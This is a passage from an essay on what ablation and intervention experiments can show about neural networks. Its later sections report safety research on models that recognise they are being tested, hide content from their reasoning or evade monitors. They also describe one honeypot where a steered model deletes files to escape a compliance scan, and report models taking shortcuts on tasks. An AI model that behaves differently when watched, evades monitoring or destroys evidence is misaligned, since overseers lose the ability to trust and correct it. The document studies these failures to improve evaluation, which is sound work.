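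The chip has no part dedicated to any one game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Yet some transistors mattered to only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording warned that a transistor's importance to one game is only indirect evidence of its role and is unlikely to carry over to other games. They also tried several other standard methods from neuroscience and concluded that these found structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

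Single instructions, such as "add these two numbers", might have been a better test than games, because the harmful removals would probably have clustered in the circuits that do addition. But to choose that test, an experimenter must already suspect that the chip works by carrying out instructions, and the results of the removals give no reason to suspect this. Researchers who ablate language models have the same difficulty. People defined the task of indirect object identification, and the model may not process it as a separate task.

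### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long known that when a patient fails one task but not another, this is weak evidence that the damaged part of the brain is specific to the failed task. Suppose both tasks use the same mental resource, and the harder one needs 80% of it while the easier one needs 50%. A patient whose injury leaves 60% will fail only the harder task.

Neuropsychologists look for a *double dissociation*, in which one injury impairs one task but spares another, and a different injury does the reverse. In two famous cases, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting new memories, while the patient K.F. could learn new material but could hold only one or two digits in mind. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases, since each task would have to be harder than the other. Many researchers concluded that short-term and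 long-term memory are separate modules.

A double dissociation rules out a single shared resource, but it does not imply one module per task. In an invented example, P and Q each equal 1 when that part works and 0 when it does not. The score on task 1 is 0.7P + 0.3Q, the score on task 2 is 0.3P + 0.7Q, and the pass mark is 0.5. Removing P causes failure only on task 1, and removing Q causes failure only on task 2, even though both tasks use both parts.

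| Part removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 (pass) | 1.0 (pass) |
| P | 0.3 (fail) | 0.7 (pass) |
| Q | 0.7 (pass) | 0.3 (fail) |

The pattern of passes and failures is a perfect double dissociation, although both parts contribute to both tasks.

David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) showed that the effects of damaging a trained network can suggest separate modules that the network doesn't have. The network read words by working out their meaning from their letters and then their pronunciation from their meaning. Half of its 40 words were concrete and half abstract. Damaging the connections from letters to meaning impaired the abstract words more. Severe damage to a group of "clean-up" units, which pulled a rough meaning towards the nearest known one, impaired the concrete words more. Patients show both patterns, which look like evidence for separate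 stores of concrete and abstract words, but the network had no such stores. Its concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up units could repair a damaged concrete word more easily, and reading concrete words came to depend on those units.

Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same place that differed only in which connections they happened to destroy. Their effects varied so much that conclusions from one or two patients could be misleading.

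The lesions in Plaut's network still showed that the two sets of connections play different roles, but it would be a mistake to define those roles by the tasks the experimenter happened to test. Li and Subramani's specificity gap extends the same reasoning to six tasks. A large gap shows that different tasks rely on different neurons, but not that each set of neurons is a module for its task.

### The logical form of the inference

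Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, write out published arguments in formal logic to examine a similar inference, made when comparing neural networks with brains. The argument they find most often has the form "if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do; this model correlates with them; therefore it does what humans do."

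The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Guest and Martin point out that scientists do not really believe the premise. If they did, they would have to accept that a model which fails to do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Yet when tiny changes to the pixels make an image classifier label a panda a gibbon, researchers usually conclude only that the model needs adjustment. The converse premise, that a model which did what humans do would correlate with human data, is plausible. With that premise, however, inferring the mechanism from the correlation is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

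The same analysis applies to ablation. Three arguments are possible, and none of them is sound in general:

1. If X does B, removing X disrupts B. Removing X disrupts B. Therefore X does B. This affirms the consequent.
2. If removing X disrupts B, X does B. Removing X disrupts B. Therefore X does B. This is valid, but the radio shows that the first premise is false.
3. If X does B, removing X disrupts B. Removing X does not disrupt B. Therefore X does not do B. This is also valid, but the first premise is false when another part can take over.

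An ablation can be evidence of a part's function. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same damage would occur if the hypothesis about that function were false. Few researchers would claim that an ablation proves a function by deduction, and Guest and Martin themselves say they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems.

Removing a transistor from the microprocessor stopped Donkey Kong in at least 1,560 of 3,510 cases, or 44%, although none of the transistors was dedicated to the game. Even if removing a dedicated transistor always stopped the game, seeing the game stop would multiply the odds that a transistor was dedicated by at most 1/0.44, or roughly 2.3. Odds of 1 to 100 would rise to at most about 2.3 to 100. Predicting a specific, unusual form of damage would be a much better test.

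### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

You can find out how often a method gives false positives by applying it where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

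In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They cite reports that such networks yield plausible heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoder features, circuits and matches to high-level algorithms.

In their own experiments, they trained a probe on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same for 20 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model beat random guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the trained model's probes were distinguishable from those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

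The test works by counting. If *k* of the *B* random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048). If even one random network matches the trained model, the p-value rises to 2/21 (about 0.095), which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If the researchers also corrected for testing many layers, as the salmon example showed they should, no layer could pass. The failure on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers contain nothing beyond what random weights provide, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. Using more random networks would make the test more sensitive.

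An experimenter who uses ablation to find a circuit could apply the same control. They would have to repeat the whole search on each random network, and could score the resulting circuit by how well it reproduces that network's own outputs. But Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". Passing shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not that it is correct.

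They regard *identification* as the deeper problem. A quantity or an explanation is identified if unlimited data of the kind the method collects could single out one answer. The effect of ablating a component is identified because it has exactly one value once the experimenter has fixed the intervention, the inputs and the measure. The claim that the mechanism resides in that component is not identified when several sets of components are each enough for the behaviour, which searches for circuits have shown can happen. Collecting more sentences makes the estimate of the effect more precise but doesn't help locate the mechanism.

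Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers first specify the causal questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. An explanation is identified if it alone has the smallest error. Adding harder questions, such as what happens after further removals, or allowing fewer kinds of explanation can separate explanations that would otherwise tie. The result still depends on the chosen questions, which is consistent with Méloux and colleagues' view that no network has a single correct explanation for every purpose.

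### Stating the assumptions

Econometricians face the same problem when they claim that a policy had an effect, and they are expected to state the assumptions their claim depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want the same from researchers who study the internals of neural networks. For an experiment that ablates a neuron to study a concept, they list three assumptions, none of which the measured effect can confirm: the network represents the concept in that neuron or a small group of neurons, the ablation removes the whole representation, and the change in behaviour reflects the concept and not something else.

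Lin and Liu looked for such statements in 30 papers and report that none has a section devoted to them. This finding is much weaker than it sounds, because the two people who classified the papers saw only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and an abstract would rarely reveal that a paper has such a section. Their agreement on whether a paper at least partly disclosed its assumptions was also poor, at 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

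A separate audit of ten papers did search the main texts. It found no section dedicated to assumptions either, but six papers discussed them partially. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the results do not estimate how common the omission is. A dedicated section is also a narrow standard, since authors can state an assumption anywhere in a paper.

Lin and Liu also found that papers often present a good score as if it established the causal claim. In the larger audit, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did this, depending on how they settled disagreements between the two readers. In the smaller one, only two of the ten papers clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were written mainly to criticize existing methods. These counts are also uncertain, but the distinction between a score and a causal claim does not depend on them. Concluding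 from a measured drop of 1.5 in the logit difference that a head selects the name requires reasons for ruling out other explanations.

Lin and Liu recommend that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. To keep these lists from becoming boilerplate, they want authors to pair each core assumption with a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.

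### Statistical guarantees

Sampling error is easier to handle. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method for putting reliable error bounds on the scores of ablation and patching experiments. The researcher first defines the score, which must lie between 0 and 1, as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions.

If the number of tests *n* is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

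√(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*),

where *δ* is the accepted probability that the true average lies outside the margin. For 2,000 tests and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is about 0.03. But many researchers check the score as the experiment runs and stop when it looks good, which makes errors more likely than 5%. Asiaee's remedy is to divide the 5% among all the possible stopping points. The *n*th gets a share of 6*δ*/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to *δ* however long the experiment runs. The margin after 2,000 tests grows to about 0.07, and the researcher can stop at any time. A more elaborate method, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduces it to about 0.005.

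Asiaee tested the method on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The experiment runs the model on an altered sentence, restores the circuit's activations from the original sentence, and measures how much of the original logit difference returns. Average recovery was between 96% and 97% for every circuit. With the tighter method, 357 tests were enough to certify at least 95% recovery for the 13-head circuit, and 840 for the 3-head circuit.

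Such precise scores still do not identify the mechanism. Three heads scored nearly as well as 13, so a researcher can hardly use the score to decide which heads belong in the explanation. The method also caps recovery at 100%, which hides any overshoot.

The guarantee also applies only to the chosen interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each test replaced some of the remaining units' activations with those from another image, in both the full and the reduced network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. For the best reduced network, the answers matched 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

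### Ablation alongside other methods

These criticisms apply most strongly to researchers who rely on ablation alone. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by coordinating several strategies. *Decomposition* breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, and *localization* assigns each function to a part of the system. Systematic experimental manipulation, such as ablation, tests these assignments. *Recomposition* rebuilds the system from its parts to check whether the explanation works.

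Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, an image classifier with a group of neurons that seemed to detect curves. Olah and colleagues used several kinds of evidence:

- They generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and sorted the neurons into families by what these images showed.
- They followed the connections backwards and found that the curve detectors combine the outputs of simpler detectors for lines and early curves.
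- They confirmed that the neurons responded to curves in natural photographs.
- They considered the possibility that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects. To exclude it, they tested artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference.
- They set the weights of a new curve-detecting circuit by hand, following the structure they had found. Its responses closely resembled those of the original.

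With this evidence, researchers can answer questions that a removal leaves open. If ablating the neurons had made the classifier worse at recognizing wheels, the neurons might have been detecting either curves in general or particular round objects. Researchers could use the artificial curves to distinguish between these explanations.

Olah and colleagues built the circuit by hand from a proposed mechanism and checked that it detected curves, rather than inferring the mechanism from damage as in an ablation study. This shows only that the mechanism is sufficient, since other mechanisms might detect curves equally well. But they had read the circuit's structure from the weights of the original network, which makes it much less likely that the original detects curves in some other way.

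Kästner and Crook are more optimistic about explaining AI systems than brains, partly because researchers know every weight and can perform any experiment. Such access is not enough by itself. Jonas and Kording could read and change every transistor, but their removals tested no hypothesis about what any transistor computed. Olah and colleagues had such a hypothesis about the curve circuit and designed experiments that could refute it. But that circuit has about 50,000 parameters and performs only one simple function in an old network. Kästner and Crook accept that this kind of research takes far more time and money than ordinary methods of explanation and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

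### What an ablation tests

*Causal Abstraction*, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, describes precisely how little an ablation assumes about a mechanism. It treats an explanation as a small causal model and asks whether the network behaves as that model predicts when someone intervenes on both. An ablation needs a model with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the part has been removed. The model gives the network's normal output unless the switch is on, when it gives the degraded behaviour the researcher predicted, such as failing to mention dogs in captions for photographs of dogs.

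The three-variable model has no variable for the concept itself, which could take the value "dog" or "cat", so it can't predict what would happen if the network represented a cat instead of a dog. An ablation can therefore support the claim that the network uses a concept, but it does not show how. For the radio, the model is that it plays music with the resistor and howls without it, which is true whether the resistor suppresses howls or sets the amplification.

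### An interchange intervention, step by step

In a richer hypothesis, researchers specify what value a part holds and how later parts use it. They can test this with an *interchange intervention*, a form of patching in which researchers use an explicit algorithm to predict the result. A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a small network that adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The hypothesis is that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, which a later step adds to the third.

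1. Run the algorithm on the first input, [1, 3, 5]. The intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the second input, [4, 5, 6]. The intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to the first input, but replace the intermediate sum of 4 with the 9 from the second. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on both inputs and record L3's activation on the second.
5. Run the network on the first input again, with L3 set to the recorded activation. The hypothesis predicts an output of 14.

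The answer 14 is wrong for both inputs, so the network could hardly produce it by ignoring the change or by switching to the second input entirely. Other hypotheses about L3 predict other outputs:

| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| Only the third number | 10 |
| Only the second | 11 |
| Only the first | 12 |
| The second and third | 12 |
| The first and third | 13 |
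| The first and second | 14 |
| All three | 15 |

Two of the hypotheses predict 12, so a single swap cannot always tell the hypotheses apart. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100%, because it gets its answers by a different method from the algorithm's.

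Zeroing L3 would be less informative unless the researcher knew how the neuron encodes the sum. If L3's activation equals the sum, setting it to zero on [1, 3, 5] gives an output of 5. But if L3 stores 10 minus the sum, zero stands for a sum of 10, and the output is 15. The swap gives 14 under either encoding, because the swapped-in activation comes from a run of the network and so already uses its encoding.

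The same method would have been better than removal for testing a hypothesis about addition in Jonas and Kording's study. Suppose, in decimal terms, that some transistors hold the digit to carry. Adding 17 and 5 gives 22, with a carry of 1. If the state of those transistors is replaced with their "no carry" state from adding 2 and 3, the result should be exactly 12. A transistor that only supplied power to the adder would not pass this test, though removing it would also ruin the sum.

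Researchers can also swap values that the hypothesis treats as equal. The first two numbers in [2, 2, 7] also add up to 4, so copying L3 from that input into the run on [1, 3, 5] should leave the output at 9. If L3 held only the first number, the output would be 10. A method called *causal scrubbing* makes these swaps throughout a network. Geiger and colleagues class it as a form of ablation because it checks that the behaviour survives, rather than changing a value in the algorithm to predict a new output.

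### How far interchange interventions reach

Interchange interventions are a demanding test because they produce many predictions, any of which could fail. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to copy the first pair's result from one input into another. For example, if the first pair matches and the second does not, the answer is "false", and copying in "does not match" for the first pair should change it to "true". Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it passed every such test.

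Trained networks are harder because nobody knows in advance which activations correspond to which step. The number of places to check grows very quickly if a value may be stored across several neurons, or in directions across many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* addresses this by learning a rotation of the activations that makes the network match the algorithm as closely as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that the method finds the pair-comparing algorithm in a trained network whose weights show no sign of that algorithm.

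However, a search for the best match can succeed too easily. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find an algorithm even in a random network. This happens when the translation between activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, because the translation can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. A rotation is much more restricted, but it still has many adjustable numbers. A researcher who learns a rotation should test it on inputs that the search did not use, and should run the same search on random copies of the network to see how high it can score when there is no algorithm to find.

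## Using ablation results to edit models and assess their safety

Developers may use the results of ablations and related interventions to decide which weights to change, or as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. A result can be useful for either purpose without explaining the whole mechanism, but a developer who misreads it may change the wrong weights or release an unsafe model.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

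If a language model gives an outdated answer, its developers can try to change that one fact without retraining the model. A natural first step is to find the weights that store the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 using causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores the original activations in parts of the network. They found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP layers, so their editing method, ROME, changes one MLP block in that region. It adds a matrix *uv*ᵀ to the block's second weight matrix, so that the block's output gains a multiple of the vector *u* that depends on how well the neurons' activations match *v*.

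The plan works on average, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it works fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer:

tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

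For a prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 after corruption. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

They then used ROME at the same layer to insert a false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The *rewrite score* is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. A rise from 0.02 to 0.90 gives a score of 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

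If editing a fact where it is stored helps, layers with larger tracing effects should have higher rewrite scores. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

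Those figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain, and much of the 94.7% may come from the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, as well as four other tasks that they designed to resemble causal tracing more closely.

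| Task | Prompt | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Original | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Original | Bring back the answer given when the subject is corrupted |
| Fact erasure | Original | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Original | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Corrupted subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance in these experiments. This left much more for the tracing effect to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relation was strongest for fact forcing, which uses the same corrupted prompts as causal tracing but has little practical use. Neither editing five layers at once, to match the five that the tracing restored, nor measuring localization by zeroing activations instead of restoring them strengthened the relation. The second result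 shows that the relation is also weak for ablation in the strict sense.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose the MLP block in layer 16 adds 5 to the logit of "Spain", and the rest of the network affects every country's logit equally. An editor could change layer 6 to add 8 to the logit of "Sweden". If the layers in between leave that addition alone, the model answers "Sweden", although layer 16 still adds 5 to the logit of "Spain". On this hypothesis, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. The hypothesis doesn't explain why swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

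Causal tracing and editing therefore seem to measure different things: which activations carry a fact during a run, and which weights can change the answer. Many researchers had used successful edits to confirm that they had found the right component. In the example, an edit to layer 6 succeeds although the fact is in layer 16, so a successful edit confirms little unless edits elsewhere fail. A developer who wants to delete information, not just change an answer, needs to test separately whether the original information remains.

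These experiments covered simple facts in English and two models of at most 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing did help to show that MLP outputs at the subject's last token are important for recalling facts, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Later work gives further reasons not to rely on localization to decide where to edit. Li and Janson showed that the layers that seem important in causal tracing depend on the corruption method, so part of the weak relation may come from errors in localization. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a related failure, in which a probe detects a concept accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues still include editing by localization among the safety applications in their 2026 survey.

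### When a model detects a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves similarly in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, describes a growing obstacle to checking this. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI found that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

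According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test before release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

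If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Researchers can instead try to suppress the model's internal signals of *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested, and see whether it then behaves worse.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in 2025, and published the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the ten features whose activity had grown most were for fake or fictional content.

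They then chose 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness:

- four features that had become more active during training, with the labels "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety";
- six other features, including ones for fantasy, hypothetical situations and living in a simulation;
- four differences between the activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario.

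Each experiment subtracted a multiple of one vector from the activations at every token. This is steering, which shifts the activations without setting them to a fixed value. An activation's component along a unit vector might be, for example, 2 in a test and 0.5 in ordinary use.

| Operation | Amount in a test | Amount in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 |
| Project out the vector | 0 | 0 |
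| Subtract 3 times the vector | −1 | −2.5 |

Projection removes the difference between the two situations. Subtraction moves both values towards "real", possibly beyond any that occur naturally, but keeps the difference of 1.5, so information about the test can remain.

The main experiment used 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong. In one, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan will soon expose its own misconduct, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance period without leaving a record. Anthropic also used scenarios about research sabotage and financial crime. The table gives results for the final model and, where available, its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

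| Scenarios | Mentions a test, no suppression | Misaligned actions, no suppression | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

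On the honeypots, suppressing any of the vectors made the model mention a test less often. For most vectors, this caused either no misconduct or misconduct in 1–5% of cases. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the other features. This reduced mentions of a test by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so a change of that size in an arbitrary direction is not enough to cause misconduct.

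The rise on the honeypots looks real for the most effective vectors, but its size is uncertain. The researchers adjusted the suppression strength to get the largest effects they could without making the output incoherent, and the 8–9% figure comes from the most effective of 14 vectors. That is reasonable in a search for the worst case, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. The rise on research sabotage is much less certain because it amounts to one or a few cases in 50. A model that misbehaved 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not misbehaving at all in 50 trials.

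A second experiment used longer conversations in which another AI model played the auditor, with 50 sets of instructions. Suppressing several of the vectors again increased misconduct, and the largest increases were well outside the range produced by suppressing random features. When the model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. No suppressed version behaved worse than the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

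Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the model's improvement on these tests. It found no evidence that the model had a strategy to fool evaluators. Recognizing a test may simply make ethical principles more prominent in the model's processing. But Anthropic acknowledged that even a harmless mechanism could lead it to underestimate the risk that the model will behave harmfully in use.

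### Related tests in 2026

Anthropic repeated this kind of test on Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) calls Anthropic's most capable model to date. According to a blog post by akulakov, *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse and deceive slightly more often. The changes were small but consistent, and the increased cooperation with misuse matches the main failure in Sonnet 4.5. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

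Researchers can also change what a model is told about a test, which requires no access to its activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post that describes its results as very tentative, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. The line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

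*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted their success rates in opposite directions.

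These results may be compatible, because peralice's added line also said what the benchmark measured. They suggest that "evaluation awareness" is an ambiguous target, like "not plural" in the grammatical number example. A vector for "this is fictional" may have little to do with a model's guess about what the examiners want. OpenAI's results also show that models don't necessarily behave better in tests than in real use, so removing evaluation awareness could in principle improve a model's behaviour.

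### What a rise or no rise would show

An evaluator wants to know how much more often the model would misbehave if it took the situation to be real and nothing else about the model changed. The measured rise can be larger or smaller than that. These invented cases give both figures in percentage points.

| What the suppression does | True effect of awareness | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Removes only the awareness | 9 | 9 |
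| Leaves most of the awareness in place | 9 | 1 |
| Also weakens the model's ethical judgement | 0 | 9 |
| Also makes the model too confused to carry out a plan | 9 | 0 |

A rise shows that the vector influences behaviour in these scenarios. The evaluator has to rule out the third case before attributing the rise to evaluation awareness. Comparing with random features helps only in part, because they are unlikely to affect ethical judgement in particular. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors could combine awareness with good behaviour, but considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour.

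That argument is weaker for the feature that represents fake or suspicious content, because it also promotes words such as "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model less sensitive to fraud within a scenario as well as to signs that the scenario is artificial. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same vector on requests that the model already takes to be real. If misconduct also rises on those requests, loss of evaluation awareness cannot explain that increase.

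Suppressing a vector may also impair a model's reasoning. In the compliance scan scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed a vector that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model deleted them. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without intervention, so the suppression may have impaired its reasoning.

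Anthropic also ran an earlier version of the model without manipulating it, ten times on each of the 100 honeypots, and measured the four features that had grown during training. Among runs where the model did not mention a test, these features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. This makes it less likely that the vectors matter only when an experimenter manipulates them, but the features explained very little of the variation between runs.

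If misconduct does not rise, the result is harder to interpret. Other directions may carry the same information, and later components may offset the change, as they do in self-repair. If the model mentions a test less often, the suppression had some effect, but it may have stopped the model from writing about the test without stopping it from detecting one. The scenario may also give the model too little reason to misbehave. In the financial crime scenarios, the model rarely mentioned a test even before the suppression, so the lack of misconduct is weak evidence about the role of awareness.

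A null result is more informative if the same intervention works elsewhere. Anthropic found that suppression had larger effects on the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, sometimes raising misconduct on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate. The method can therefore detect a dependence on awareness in a closely related model. The smaller effect on the final version is some evidence that its behaviour had improved for reasons other than awareness, although the final version may represent tests in ways the chosen vectors miss.

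The comparison with Sonnet 4 has a similar limit. If Sonnet 4 also behaves better when it detects a test, suppressing its awareness of being tested would raise its 11% rate too, and the newer model's advantage would be larger than it appears. But comparing the two models does not put an upper limit on how often either would misbehave in real use, because the suppression may have been incomplete in both.

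### Measurable goals and stated assumptions

An intervention can be useful even if nobody fully understands why it works. Joshi and colleagues describe *pragmatic interpretability* as an emerging approach in which researchers try to improve results on measurable proxies instead of using a model's internals to explain its behaviour. The approach has precursors in the view that researchers should judge an explanation by how well it serves its purpose. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in research on model internals.

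Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its system cards, though not as a defence of this view. It describes interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour in the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism behind its results, but still recommends that developers examine models' internals as a standard part of pre-release safety testing. If suppression reveals a gap between tests and real use, developers can make the tests more realistic and repeat the experiment.

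Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the *estimand* (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the kinds of intervention they are considering, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They present this as a complement to the pragmatic approach because it helps specify when success on a proxy should carry over to new conditions. They argue that without it, a method can succeed in the laboratory and fail in deployment because the evidence addressed a different question. Lin and Liu's proposal that authors list and test their assumptions has the same aim.

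The Sonnet 4.5 experiment estimates how much subtracting a particular vector at a particular strength changes the model's misconduct on 100 honeypots. Safety evaluators want to know how often the model will misbehave in real use. To infer that from the experiment, they have to assume that the vector captures the relevant awareness, that subtracting it does little else, and that the honeypots resemble the situations that matter.

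To edit a fact, a developer can often just try several layers, check that the new answer holds for paraphrases and that related facts stay the same, and keep the best edit. Hase and colleagues found that always editing a fairly early MLP layer works better than editing the layer with the strongest tracing result for each fact.

Developers can sometimes check safety assessments in the same way. They could use comparisons like those of Hsu and Arnesen to test whether a model's behaviour under suppression predicts its behaviour in real use better than ordinary test results do. This is feasible for common failures, such as ignoring a warning. For rare and very harmful actions, developers have few or no real cases to compare with, and they need the assessment before such a case occurs. They then have to rely on the causal assumptions, so stating those assumptions and testing the ones they can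 is most important in these cases.
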